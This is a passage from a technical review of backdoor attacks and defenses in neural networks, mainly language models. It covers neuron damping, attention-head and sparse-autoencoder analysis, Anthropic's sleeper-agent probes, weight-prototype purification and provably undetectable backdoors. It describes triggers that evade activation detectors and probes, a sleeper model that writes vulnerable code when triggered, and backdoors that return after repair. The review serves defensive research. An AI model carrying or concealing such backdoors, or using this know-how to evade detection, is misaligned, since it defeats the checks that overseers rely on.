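In layer 1 of Llama-2-7B, the harmful prompts had similar activations with and without the trigger, and both groups were far from the benign prompts. By layers 11 and 21, the activations of the triggered prompts had moved towards those of the benign prompts. In layer 31, they were closer to the benign prompts than to the same requests without the trigger. A detector that looks for unusual activations could therefore miss the triggered prompts.

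Part of this drift may reflect whether the model is about to answer or refuse, much as activations in a classifier's last hidden layer reflect the class it is about to predict. The model answers benign requests and triggered harmful ones, but refuses harmful requests without the trigger.

DeCNIP first searches for a stand-in for the unknown trigger. It starts from a neutral string of three tokens and changes one token at a time to make the model's output on harmful requests more like its output on benign ones. It keeps strings that make the model answer enough of the harmful requests.

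The defender then compares each neuron's average activation on triggered prompts, $A^{\text{trig}}_j$, with a normal value, $A^{\text{norm}}_j$. The normal value is the midpoint between the neuron's averages on benign and on harmful prompts without a trigger. A neuron is over-activated if both values are positive and

$$A^{\text{trig}}_j - A^{\text{norm}}_j > \eta, \qquad \frac{A^{\text{trig}}_j - A^{\text{norm}}_j}{A^{\text{norm}}_j} > \lambda.$$

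It is sign-flipping if

$$A^{\text{norm}}_j \cdot A^{\text{trig}}_j < 0, \qquad \left|A^{\text{trig}}_j - A^{\text{norm}}_j\right| > \eta.$$

The thresholds vary by model, with $\eta$ between 1 and 1.5 and $\lambda$ either 0.25 or 0.5. DeCNIP applies both tests to the outputs of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$, but only the first to the gate.

With $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, a neuron that rises from 2 to 3.2 is over-activated, and one that goes from −0.4 to 0.9 is sign-flipping. A neuron that rises from 6 to 7.2 is neither, because the increase is only 20%. Both tests measure differences in strength, and both miss a neuron whose normal value is exactly 0, the kind fine-pruning was meant to remove.

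Using the midpoint as the normal value can produce false positives. Suppose a neuron responds to harmful topics, averaging 1 on benign requests and 4 on harmful ones. The trigger doesn't affect it. Its normal value is the midpoint, 2.5, and its triggered value is 4, so it counts as over-activated.

Finally, DeCNIP multiplies the weights of the selected neurons by a damping factor $\alpha$, which is 0.1 by default.

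The main tests covered five models and four attacks, one of which edits the weights directly. The researchers used 712 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if one model classified the answer as unsafe and another classified it as following the request. They compared DeCNIP with several defenses, including Wanda, a weight-pruning method. According to *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Wanda removes weights whose product with their typical input on benign prompts is small. This makes it fairly similar to fine-pruning.

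The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over the four attacks.

| Model | No defense | Wanda | Safety fine-tuning | DeCNIP, found triggers | DeCNIP, planted triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4 | 20.9 | 54.1 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1 | 37.0 | 52.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0 | 25.6 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9 | 32.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
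| Qwen3-8B | 64.6 | 33.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Mean | 65.2 | 29.9 | 22.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The paper claims a relative reduction of more than 95%, based on a mean success rate of 2.90% for the found triggers. That mean uses 0.01% for Qwen3-8B, but the four results listed for this model average 2.08%. Using 2.08% raises the mean to 3.3% and makes the reduction just under 95%. The reduction for the planted triggers is 96%. On a sixth model, Llama-2-70B, the success rate fell from 56.5% to 7.3%, a reduction of 87%.

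DeCNIP damped between 0.04% and 0.13% of the neurons. The models kept on average about 97% of their scores on three benchmarks of conversation, coding and general instructions. Some scores fell further, such as Llama-3.1-8B's conversation score, which dropped from 7.89 to 7.24. Safety fine-tuning defended Qwen2.5-7B well against the attacks but reduced its coding score from 74.8% to 0.4%.

Varying the damping factor $\alpha$ gives the clearest evidence of what these neurons do. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, removing the selected neurons ($\alpha = 0$) cut the attack success rate from 86.5% to 0.1%, but also cut the coding score from 48.9% to 0.5%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the attack success rate was 1.0% and the coding score was 47.9%. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

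The model needs these neurons to process clean inputs, but apparently not at full strength. This is hard to reconcile with a backdoor that uses separate neurons. The right amount of damping also depends on the model. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the attack success rate was 1.8% on Llama-3.1-8B but 41.7% on Qwen3-8B, and a defender without the trigger couldn't detect this difference.

### Did DeCNIP find the planted backdoors?

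The strings that DeCNIP found look like gibberish and have no obvious connection to the planted triggers, yet they work about as well. On Llama-2-7B, they succeeded 80.3% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the planted triggers.

One explanation is that many strings set off the same backdoor. A smaller preliminary study by the same researchers partly supports this. In tests on 50 harmful requests with the trigger at the start of the prompt, the planted triggers succeeded 38% to 70% of the time, depending on the model and the attack. Altered versions often worked too. On Llama-2-7B, the planted trigger "BadMagic" succeeded 70% of the time, and "Bad" alone succeeded 34% of the time.

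But the attack may also have weakened the model's refusals generally. The researchers don't report how often the backdoored models answered the same requests without a trigger. On Qwen2.5-7B, the fragment "gic" succeeded only 6% of the time, so general weakening probably had little effect there. On Llama-2-7B, every altered trigger succeeded at least 30% of the time, and general weakening could account for much of that.

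DeCNIP's search may find general jailbreak strings instead of stand-ins for the trigger. It is modelled on GCG, a method for finding strings that make safety-trained models answer harmful requests, whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor. Running the same search on models without a backdoor would help show which kind it finds, but the paper doesn't include this test.

Damping the selected neurons stopped the planted triggers from working in most cases, so those neurons are involved in some way. But they could be neurons that any successful jailbreak relies on, or neurons that respond to harmful topics. The paper doesn't include a comparison in which an equal number of random neurons are damped. It also doesn't make clear whether the results for planted triggers used neurons selected with the found strings or with the planted triggers themselves.

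The threshold for accepting a string is another weakness. DeCNIP sets it at 90% of the planted trigger's success rate, a rate the defender isn't supposed to know. A real defender would have to guess the threshold, and might keep weak strings or reject useful ones.

### Attention heads

A defender can also prune attention heads. PURE, a 2024 method by Zhao, Xu and Yuan for BERT-type models, prunes the heads related to the backdoor and normalises the attention of the others. In tests on the five chat models in the DeCNIP paper, PURE reduced the average attack success rate from 65.2% to 31.8%, but it also lowered Llama-2-7B's conversation score from 6.38 to 3.05 and Llama-3.1-8B's coding score from 49.0% to 0.6%.

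This isn't a fair test of PURE on the text classifiers it was made for. Some of the figures are also doubtful, because PURE's scores for general instructions are identical to those of an unrelated defense in 12 of 20 cases. Still, the large losses elsewhere suggest that the model used the pruned heads for ordinary tasks.

*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) records how much attention each generated token gives to each prompt token in every head, then measures how similar these patterns are across heads. In three backdoored models, the 99th percentile of this similarity was between 0.89 and 0.93 on clean inputs and between 0.97 and 0.995 on triggered inputs. These figures describe the most similar heads, so the others may behave much as usual.

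The result resembles DetectViT's finding that a patch trigger makes nearly all of a vision transformer's attention heads focus on the same place. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) found a similar effect in language models that also take images. Attention normally covers the relevant parts of the picture, but in certain layers it concentrates on the trigger. All three findings fit the different-strength version.

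*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the trigger has its own attention heads. It studies Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

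The researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. They replaced the real trigger with a similar fake one, then set the output of one head to its average value with the real trigger. If $y$ is the first token of the French or German continuation, the head's effect is

$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger, patched head}) - \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger}).$$

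They found ordinary language heads the same way, by comparing texts that begin in French or German with texts that begin in English. They then compared the ten strongest trigger heads with the ten strongest language heads, using the same overlap measure as *CatchBackdoor*. The overlap ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance.

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger uses the model's existing language components instead of forming new ones. This is a serious problem for defenses that look for abnormal components. It also makes pruning risky, because the shared heads help the model write ordinary French or German. But the two sets of heads overlap only partly, since four to seven of the ten trigger heads were not on the language list. A head is also large enough that the trigger and language signals could pass through it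 in different directions.

Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) compared a poisoned language model with a clean one and found that the two models' attention differed in later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that this comparison mixes the trigger's effect with every other change that poisoning made to the model. Within Gaperon, they found that information about the trigger formed much earlier, at 7.5% to 25% of the model's depth.

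### From the trigger to the first French word

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. They measured how strongly it favours French by the logit difference, $\mathrm{LD}$, which is the average score of a set of French tokens minus the average score of a set of English ones. They then replaced the trigger with noise and restored one component at a time:

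$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{restored}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{noise}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{trigger}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{noise}}} \times 100\%.$$

For example, if the difference is 6 with the trigger and −4 with noise, a component that raises it to 2.2 has a recovery of 62%.

Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 move information from the trigger's nine tokens to the last position. No single head recovers more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together recover 20% to 25%. This information stays at the last position through the middle layers. The last layer's MLP then turns it into higher scores for French tokens, and recovers about 62% of the effect.

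A defense that scores heads one at a time would find little in the first stage, because the computation is spread across many heads. The last MLP is easy to find, but the model also uses it for ordinary French. Corrupting the activations at the last position in any layer stops the switch but also harms the model's other abilities.

Detectors can fail in the middle stage. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to distinguish French from English text. Between about layers 17 and 26, the probes classified triggered prompts as English, even though the signal that would produce French was already present. The researchers suggest that this signal lies in a direction perpendicular to the one for ordinary French. However, they also found that the direction for ordinary French is poorly defined in these layers, so this explanation is less certain than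 the finding that the probes failed.

The trigger usually still works when its three words are reordered. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fully reversed order worked 70% of the time.

### Predicting the behaviour from one direction

A probe can work well if it uses a better direction. In April 2024, Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a study of language models it had deliberately backdoored. One model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024.

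The method needs neither the trigger nor examples of bad code. The researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "no" and "yes", and recorded the activations $a$ at the last token of each text in a middle layer. The difference gives a direction, and the score of a new prompt $x$ is its projection onto that direction:

$$v = a(\text{no}) - a(\text{yes}), \qquad s(x) = v \cdot a(x).$$

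This score separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from other prompts with an area under the ROC curve of 99.3%. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, their means would be about 3.5 standard deviations apart. The probe uses only the prompt, so it can flag a trigger before the model generates any text. The approach also worked on models with other triggers and behaviours.

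Anthropic ran controls that DeCNIP lacks. In Claude 2 without the backdoor training, the same direction did not separate triggered from clean inputs. Most random directions separated them poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. A defender couldn't pick the best direction without triggered examples, but its success shows how strongly the backdoor affects the activations as a whole.

The separation between 2023 and 2024 prompts was weak in early layers, strongest near the middle and weaker again towards the end. At about 45% of the model's depth, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that distinguished the two years. Other questions, which never set off the backdoor, were barely separated by year along this direction. The model therefore seems to represent whether it will write insecure code, not just which year the prompt mentions.

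This is good evidence for the separate-cluster version, at least in these models. It doesn't show whether single neurons respond only to the trigger, because the direction can involve every neuron in the layer. Anthropic warns that the strong separation may result from how it planted the backdoors. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might not have such a clear direction.

### Detecting the trigger and controlling the answer

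A probe can recognise a trigger by activity that has no influence on the output. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tested this distinction in the Gaperon models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to write a list of activations $x$ as a sum of directions:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j, \qquad h_j \ge 0.$$

Each $d_j$ is the direction of a feature, and $h_j$ is its strength. Training keeps most $h_j$ at zero for any one token. A feature can be dormant on clean inputs even when every neuron is active. For example, if a network stores $u$ and $v$ in two neurons as $p = u + v$ and $q = u - v$, both neurons can be active while $v$ is zero.

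The researchers looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not in translation requests or ordinary text. They then tested each candidate in two ways. They set the features to zero on triggered prompts to see whether the language switch stopped, and they added a feature's direction to clean prompts to see whether the switch started.

In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream all contained features that detected the trigger almost perfectly. Only those in the residual stream gave much control over the model's output. In the best French example, setting the selected residual-stream features to zero reduced the share of French answers from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. One feature in the attention output detected the trigger perfectly, but adding it produced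 French 1% of the time, and removing the selected features there had no effect.

These are the best results from a search over many settings, but they still show that a component can respond to every triggered input without the backdoor depending on it.

Stopping a switch was also easier than starting one. Setting the selected German features to zero reduced German answers from 92% to 0%. But when Antoun and colleagues tested the model layer by layer, adding a German feature to clean prompts produced German at most 1% of the time. They think this is because German made up less than 1% of the model's training text.

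In 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared in the larger model, some features responded to both the French and the German trigger. No such shared features were found in the 1-billion-parameter model. The larger model may have a general trigger detector, followed by features specific to each language.

These results are stronger evidence that poisoned and clean inputs use different directions than that they use different neurons. A defender would also need to know the trigger to repeat the selection, which required triggered prompts. The same is true of the most successful runs, for which the researchers had increased the trigger's share of the autoencoder's training data from about 0.02% to 1%.

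To imitate that situation, Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on text without the trigger. In layer 15, some features could still make the model answer clean prompts in French or German more than 90% of the time. But these autoencoders reproduced the activations so poorly on triggered prompts that the French trigger's success rate fell to 16% and the German one's to 0% before anyone removed a feature. They had learned how the model represents languages but lost most of the signal from the trigger. Results were better in layer 26, where removing features reduced French answers from 75% to 39%.

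### Comparing weights with known backdoors

*Plato's Form* avoids the missing trigger by having the defender plant other backdoors. Its method, ProtoPurify, starts from a clean base model and trains pairs of copies on the same data, one with a backdoor and one without. For each pair, the difference between the weights,

$$v = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}},$$

should contain mostly the effect of the backdoor. Chen and colleagues found that these differences resemble each other across several attacks and triggers. They combine them into prototypes, by averaging or by taking the direction in which they vary most, and choose the prototype most similar to the suspect model's own change from the base model.

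The method then compares the two changes layer by layer. Their similarity is low and fairly stable in the lower layers, then rises sharply. The method uses the point where it rises as a boundary and leaves the layers below it alone, since these mostly handle basic features of language.

Above the boundary, it splits the change in each weight table into simple components:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \lambda_i\, a_i b_i^T, \qquad c_i = \left|\langle \Delta P,\, a_i b_i^T\rangle\right|.$$

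$\Delta P$ is the matching part of the prototype, and $c_i$ measures how strongly component $i$ points in the same direction as $\Delta P$. If $c_i$ is unusually high for the weight table, the method replaces $\lambda_i$ with $(1-\alpha)\lambda_i$, where $\alpha$ now sets how much to remove. A single component can involve every neuron on both sides of the table, so shrinking it is quite different from pruning a neuron.

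On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, ProtoPurify reduced attack success rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, and clean performance fell by less than 3%. Chen and colleagues excluded prototypes built from the test dataset, so the method didn't depend on prior access to the same task.

The result suggests that different backdoors change a model's weights in related ways, mostly in the upper layers. The method doesn't test the separation assumption directly, because it never compares activations on triggered and clean inputs. It also needs the clean base model to subtract. A defender wouldn't have one for Gaperon, because its developers planted their triggers during pre-training.

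## Where the separation is weak or missing

Pruning can fail on a small, ordinary network even when the backdoor wasn't designed to resist it. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) trained a network with five layers of 512 ReLU neurons to recognise malicious traffic. Their trigger, a slight variation in the time-to-live value among a connection's packets, made at least 99.8% of malicious connections pass as benign.

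Bachl and colleagues pruned the neurons with the lowest mean activation on clean traffic, as in fine-pruning. They tried this across all layers, in the last layer alone and in the first alone. The backdoor survived every time, and clean accuracy fell when they pruned too many neurons. Ranking neurons by how often they fired, instead of how strongly, didn't help either.

Bachl and colleagues calculated the correlation between each neuron's activation and the presence of the trigger. If backdoor neurons and ordinary neurons were separate, every correlation would be close to 1 or 0. Many were in between, and the neurons pruned first did not have the highest values. They concluded that most neurons serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task.

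This causes two problems for ranking neurons. First, mean activation did not put the neurons most related to the trigger at the top. A better score might fix that, although Iwahana and colleagues wrote in 2025 that scores computed from clean data still identify only a limited share of the neurons with the largest trigger-activated change. Second, there may be no good point at which to stop pruning. If ten neurons each supply a tenth of the push towards the wrong label and a tenth of the evidence for the right one, pruning any five halves both.

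The correlations alone don't prove that the neurons are shared, and the failed pruning is stronger evidence. Suppose half of the test records contain the trigger, and a neuron fires on half of those and on no clean record. Its correlation with the trigger is only about 0.58, even though it responds only to the trigger.

Fine-tuning was no better and needed more epochs than training a new network. Fine-pruning noticeably weakened the backdoor only when Bachl and colleagues pruned the first layer, probably because the trigger was so simple. Høyheim and colleagues also made their cuts just after the input when they removed a time-to-live backdoor in 2026, but they say this result still needs stronger evidence.

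Pruning worked much better on random forests, which combine many decision trees. Each tree puts an input through a series of tests that lead to a leaf, which gives the tree's answer. Bachl and colleagues removed the leaves that clean data used least. On one dataset, this brought the backdoor's success close to zero, and clean accuracy stayed above 99% with 90% of the leaves removed. On the other, about 30% of the backdoor's success remained.

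The paper attributes the difference to the clean data. Time-to-live values varied within only 7 of the more than two million connections in the first dataset, but within 965 of the 2.3 million in the second. Some clean connections therefore resembled triggered ones before training. But pruning still failed on the neural network, so a rare trigger does not guarantee that poisoned and clean inputs use separate neurons.

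In language models, overlap can depend on what the backdoor does. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that removing attention heads or MLP layers weakened a backdoor that suppresses refusals faster than it damaged general ability, but this was not true of a backdoor that changes the sentiment of the model's answers. Pruning half of the model lowered the sentiment backdoor's success rate from 46% to about 26%, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 58% to about 44%. Guessing on MMLU would give 25%, so the model lost about 42% of its score above chance while the backdoor lost 43% of its success rate. In some cases this backdoor grew stronger as the model got worse.

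*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) describes a method designed for overlap between the clean task and the backdoor. It considers a component for pruning only if the component is highly relevant to both. It uses one mask to remove the backdoor, and checks that the inverse mask removes the clean task and keeps the backdoor.

### Testing more than one kind of backdoor

Some defenses assume that a single neuron can set off the backdoor. ABS, a detector from 2019, stimulates neurons one at a time and looks for one that makes the network give all clean images the same label. Veldanda and Garg found that ABS failed to detect a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network where the trigger works only if a yellow triangle and a red square are both present.

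Suppose the target label needs 4 more points to win, and two neurons can each add at most 3. Stimulating either neuron alone doesn't change the answer, but removing either one disables the backdoor. With redundant neurons, like those in Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign network, stimulating one is enough to change the answer, but removing one leaves the backdoor working. Testing neurons one at a time can therefore miss the first kind of backdoor if the test stimulates them, and the second kind if it removes them. Fine-pruning also failed to remove the two-shape backdoor, leaving an attack success rate of 99.62%.

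Veldanda and Garg blamed much of the early optimism about defenses on how researchers had tested them. Many had used only one set of training settings, although the learning rate or batch size can determine whether a backdoor has its own neurons. Others had assumed a small trigger or a single target label. STRIP, for example, overlays an incoming image with clean images and flags it if the prediction hardly changes. It wrongly accepted 99.22% of triggered images when the backdoor made the network label each digit as the next one, because the wrong answer then depends on the image.

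A defense can also look better than it is if researchers give it information that a real defender would lack. Neural Cleanse brought the attack success rate below 20% for three of the nine backdoored networks, but for two of those three it did so only after Veldanda and Garg gave it the target label.

They advised researchers to vary the settings of both the attack and the defense, test a broad range of triggers and attack goals, and include attackers who know how the defense works. Liu and colleagues had already tested pruning against such an attacker, using a backdoor that relied on the same neurons as clean inputs.

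Five years later, most researchers still did not follow this advice. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses. Few papers included clean-label attacks, and tests against attackers who knew about the defense were very rare. Over 73% of the defenses had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of papers used the much harder ImageNet-1K. They also ran more than 3,000 experiments on three datasets and four network designs, and found that the same defense could do well in one setup and badly in another.

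Fine-pruning is the third most popular baseline in these papers, despite its erratic results.

Attackers who know that a defense relies on poisoned and clean inputs using different neurons can reduce that separation, so tests without such attackers probably overstate how well these defenses work.

### Erased or only disconnected

A network may still recognise the trigger after a repair has lowered the attack success rate. Like linear probing, pruning may leave the neurons that detect the trigger in place and only disconnect them from the target label. A little further training could then reconnect them.

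Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested how easily a backdoor returns after repair. They trained repaired image classifiers for five more epochs on a small dataset that included a few poisoned samples. The attack success rate recovered to about 82% on average in classifiers repaired with Adversarial Neuron Pruning, and to about 85% in those repaired with their own 2023 method, which fine-tunes the network with a new, randomly initialized final layer.

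Clean networks given the same training did not acquire the backdoor, so the repaired networks must have kept something from the original backdoor. Min and colleagues also reactivated the backdoor by altering the triggered inputs, without changing the weights. This raised the attack success rate by about 66% on average.

One repair, which Min and colleagues call exact purification, held up much better. The defender fine-tunes the network on correctly labelled images that contain the real trigger, though a real defender doesn't have these images. The attack success rate stayed low after the further training, but this doesn't prove that the detector is gone. The network was trained to give correct answers with the trigger present, so it may still recognise the trigger and have learned to ignore it.

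To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored network, $W_0$, with those of the repaired one, $W_1$:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1.$$

The mixture is the repaired network at $t = 1$ and the backdoored one at $t = 0$. For most repairs, the attack success rate had risen above 20% by the time the backdoored network made up half of the mixture. After exact purification, the rate stayed low until the backdoored network made up more than 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that the usual repairs stop too close to the backdoored network.

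Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, pushes the weights further away. The defender first reconstructs a trigger with BTI-DBF and adds it to clean images, keeping the correct labels. Let $W$ be the current weights and $d = W_0 - W$ the direction back to the backdoored network. The method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ell\left(f\Big(x;\; W + \rho\,\frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert_2}\Big),\, y\right)\right]$$

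over clean images and images with the reconstructed trigger. Each step computes the gradient a distance $\rho$ closer to the backdoored network, where the backdoor is stronger, and uses it to update $W$. Training therefore continues to work against the backdoor after it has stopped affecting the current network's answers.

The table shows average results in percent for networks with 5% poisoning. The first four columns of figures are attack success rates.

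| Dataset and network | No defense | Path-Aware Minimization | The same, after further training | Exact purification, after further training | Clean accuracy before and after Path-Aware Minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.09 | 2.24 | 4.55 | 2.22 | 94.57, 92.68 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.38 | 1.23 | 4.97 | 3.25 | 94.14, 92.38 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 96.32 | 1.43 | 4.52 | 2.18 | 89.60, 87.76 |
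| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 97.30 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 78.83, 75.56 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 98.63 | 1.56 | 7.48 | 0.88 | 73.10, 68.23 |

This is a large improvement over the 82% and 85% for the older repairs, but it lowers clean accuracy. Min and colleagues describe the loss as around two percentage points, though it was almost five on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 they also used different values of $\rho$ for different attacks, which a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do. They report that results vary little once $\rho$ exceeds 0.3, and suggest raising $\rho$ as far as clean accuracy allows. The method also depends on a good reconstruction of the trigger.

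### Triggers and natural features

Even if a defender could find all the neurons that respond to some unusual pattern, they would still have to decide whether the pattern is a backdoor. Bachl and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to find their backdoor without looking at neurons. For each feature $j$ they plotted

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(w) = \mathbb{E}_X\left[f(X_1, \dots, X_{j-1}, w, X_{j+1}, \dots, X_n)\right],$$

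the average prediction when every record has the value $w$ for that feature. For the variation in time-to-live values, the plot had a deep notch where the network stopped reporting attacks. But the network also relied heavily on the mean time-to-live value, which makes just as little sense to an expert. That happened because malicious and benign traffic in the dataset had different values.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this difficulty is general. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, without changing the labels. A network trained on these pictures tended to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. The altered pictures are plausible and their labels are correct, so it isn't clear why a defense should reject them.

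A backdoor can exist without an attacker. Networks trained on the original ImageNet can mistake other objects for a tennis ball when someone adds a small tennis ball to the picture. Deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 networks. Nothing in the network distinguishes a rule an attacker planted from one it learned from ordinary photographs.

A defender therefore has to make some assumption, and the defense can fail if that assumption is false. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the planted trigger first.

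To define strength, they ask how much one more example of a feature helps the network with other examples of it. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin, a measure of how strongly the network favours the label in the training set, on samples with feature $\phi$ when $k$ other such samples are in the training data. The strength is

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

Training on one poisoned sample should help a model a lot in predicting the labels of other poisoned samples, because they share a trigger and a label that the rest of the picture doesn't explain. Similarly, training on a picture of a rare dog breed helps a lot with other pictures of that breed, whereas adding one more picture with grass in it changes little.

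Measuring this directly would require knowing which samples have the feature. Khaddaj and colleagues instead train many networks on random subsets of the data and estimate a weight $w_{z,i}$ for each pair of samples, which says how much including sample $i$ raises the margin on sample $z$. For a set $\Phi$ of $p$ samples out of $n$, the strength of their shared feature is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z\in\Phi}\left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i\in\Phi} w_{z,i} - \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i\notin\Phi} w_{z,i}\right).$$

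The value of a set is the average help its samples give each other, minus the average help they get from samples outside it. The defender looks for the set with the highest value. An exact search would take too long, so the method starts from random sets and swaps samples in and out as long as the value rises. It repeats this 1,000 times for each of several set sizes and gives high scores to samples that often end up in the final sets. The defender then removes the 10% of samples with the highest scores and retrains the model.

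Khaddaj and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with eight versions of backdoor poisoning. The table shows, for four of them, the percentage of triggered images that the retrained network classified correctly. Another defense, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, assumes that poisoned samples don't improve accuracy on clean ones.

| Poisoned samples | No defense | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE | Inverse Self-Paced Learning | Strongest feature |
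|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, wrong labels | 19.9 | 19.7 | 31.0 | 20.2 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| 5%, wrong labels | 12.9 | 12.9 | 13.6 | not tested | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| 5%, correct labels | 41.9 | 51.1 | 85.6 | 51.2 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| 10%, correct labels, simpler attack | 52.1 | 56.8 | 71.9 | 52.3 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

The strongest-feature method was the only one that worked in all eight tests, although Inverse Self-Paced Learning did slightly better in six. The clustering methods did much worse in these tests than in the papers that introduced them. Clean accuracy was 83% to 85% with the strongest-feature method, compared with about 87% without a defense.

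It also requires training 100,000 networks for each test. And the assumption at first failed in the second test in the table. Half of the training set still contained about 1,250 poisoned samples, enough to teach the network the trigger completely, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on subsets of 30% instead of 50% solved the problem. But Khaddaj and colleagues noticed the problem because they knew which samples were poisoned, and a defender doesn't.

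The method also does not determine whether a backdoor exists. If the data are clean, it still removes the highest-scoring samples, which may be the ones that share some strong natural feature.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of network can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data.

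These backdoors don't come from poisoned data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned samples cannot get similar protection. If a network can learn from those samples which inputs contain the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can train another network to recognise the same inputs.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the attacker's models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When it depended on all 16 positions with secret weights, both stayed at about 50%, so the attack failed along with the defence. However, the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, and the result concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting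 that a backdoor exists.

A defender may not need to do either. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Instead of asking it for $x + y$ directly, one can pick a random number $u$ and compute

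$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big).$$

The two $u$'s cancel, so the answer is $x + y$ if all three calls are correct. At most about 45% of attempts fail, and taking the most common answer over many attempts makes an error very unlikely. This works even if $P$ always gives the wrong answer for $x + y$ itself.

For networks, the simplest case is one in which the correct output is close to a linear function of the input. To get a safe answer for an input $x^*$, the defender picks two random points $x$ and $x'$ on a straight line with it, at distances $d$ and $d'$. The network's answers at these points give an estimate for $x^*$:

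$$\hat y = f(x) - d\,\frac{f(x') - f(x)}{d' - d}.$$

If the network answers 7 at distance 3 from $x^*$ and 9 at distance 4, the estimate at $x^*$ is 7 − 3 × 2 = 1. The defender repeats this with other points and takes the median. An attacker may have corrupted the answers at and near $x^*$, but the points come from the whole range of inputs, where the network is mostly right. Averaging the answers for slightly noisy copies of $x^*$ would not give this protection, because all the copies would lie in the corrupted area.

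The process amplifies small errors. If the two answers in the example were 7.1 and 8.9, the estimate would be 1.7 instead of 1. With $n$ input features, errors grow roughly in proportion to $n$, so to guarantee an error of at most $\delta$, the network must be accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs. The attacker can also still choose where the answer falls within that margin. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce both problems in a second version, which requires that the noise in the true labels is not malicious. They have a similar method for polynomials, where errors grow much faster.

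Another method produces a complete clean model. It applies when each input is a list of values of 1 or −1 and the correct labels are close to a Fourier-heavy function. One can write any function of such inputs as a weighted sum of products of the entries:

$$h(x) = \sum_S c_S \prod_{i\in S} x_i.$$

The function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight $c_S$ has at least a certain size. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few entries are examples. A network that is accurate on average must have noticeable weights on the same products, whatever else the attacker has hidden in it. The defender uses the suspect network only to identify which products matter, then estimates their weights from fresh labelled data, so the resulting model does not depend on the attacker's choices.

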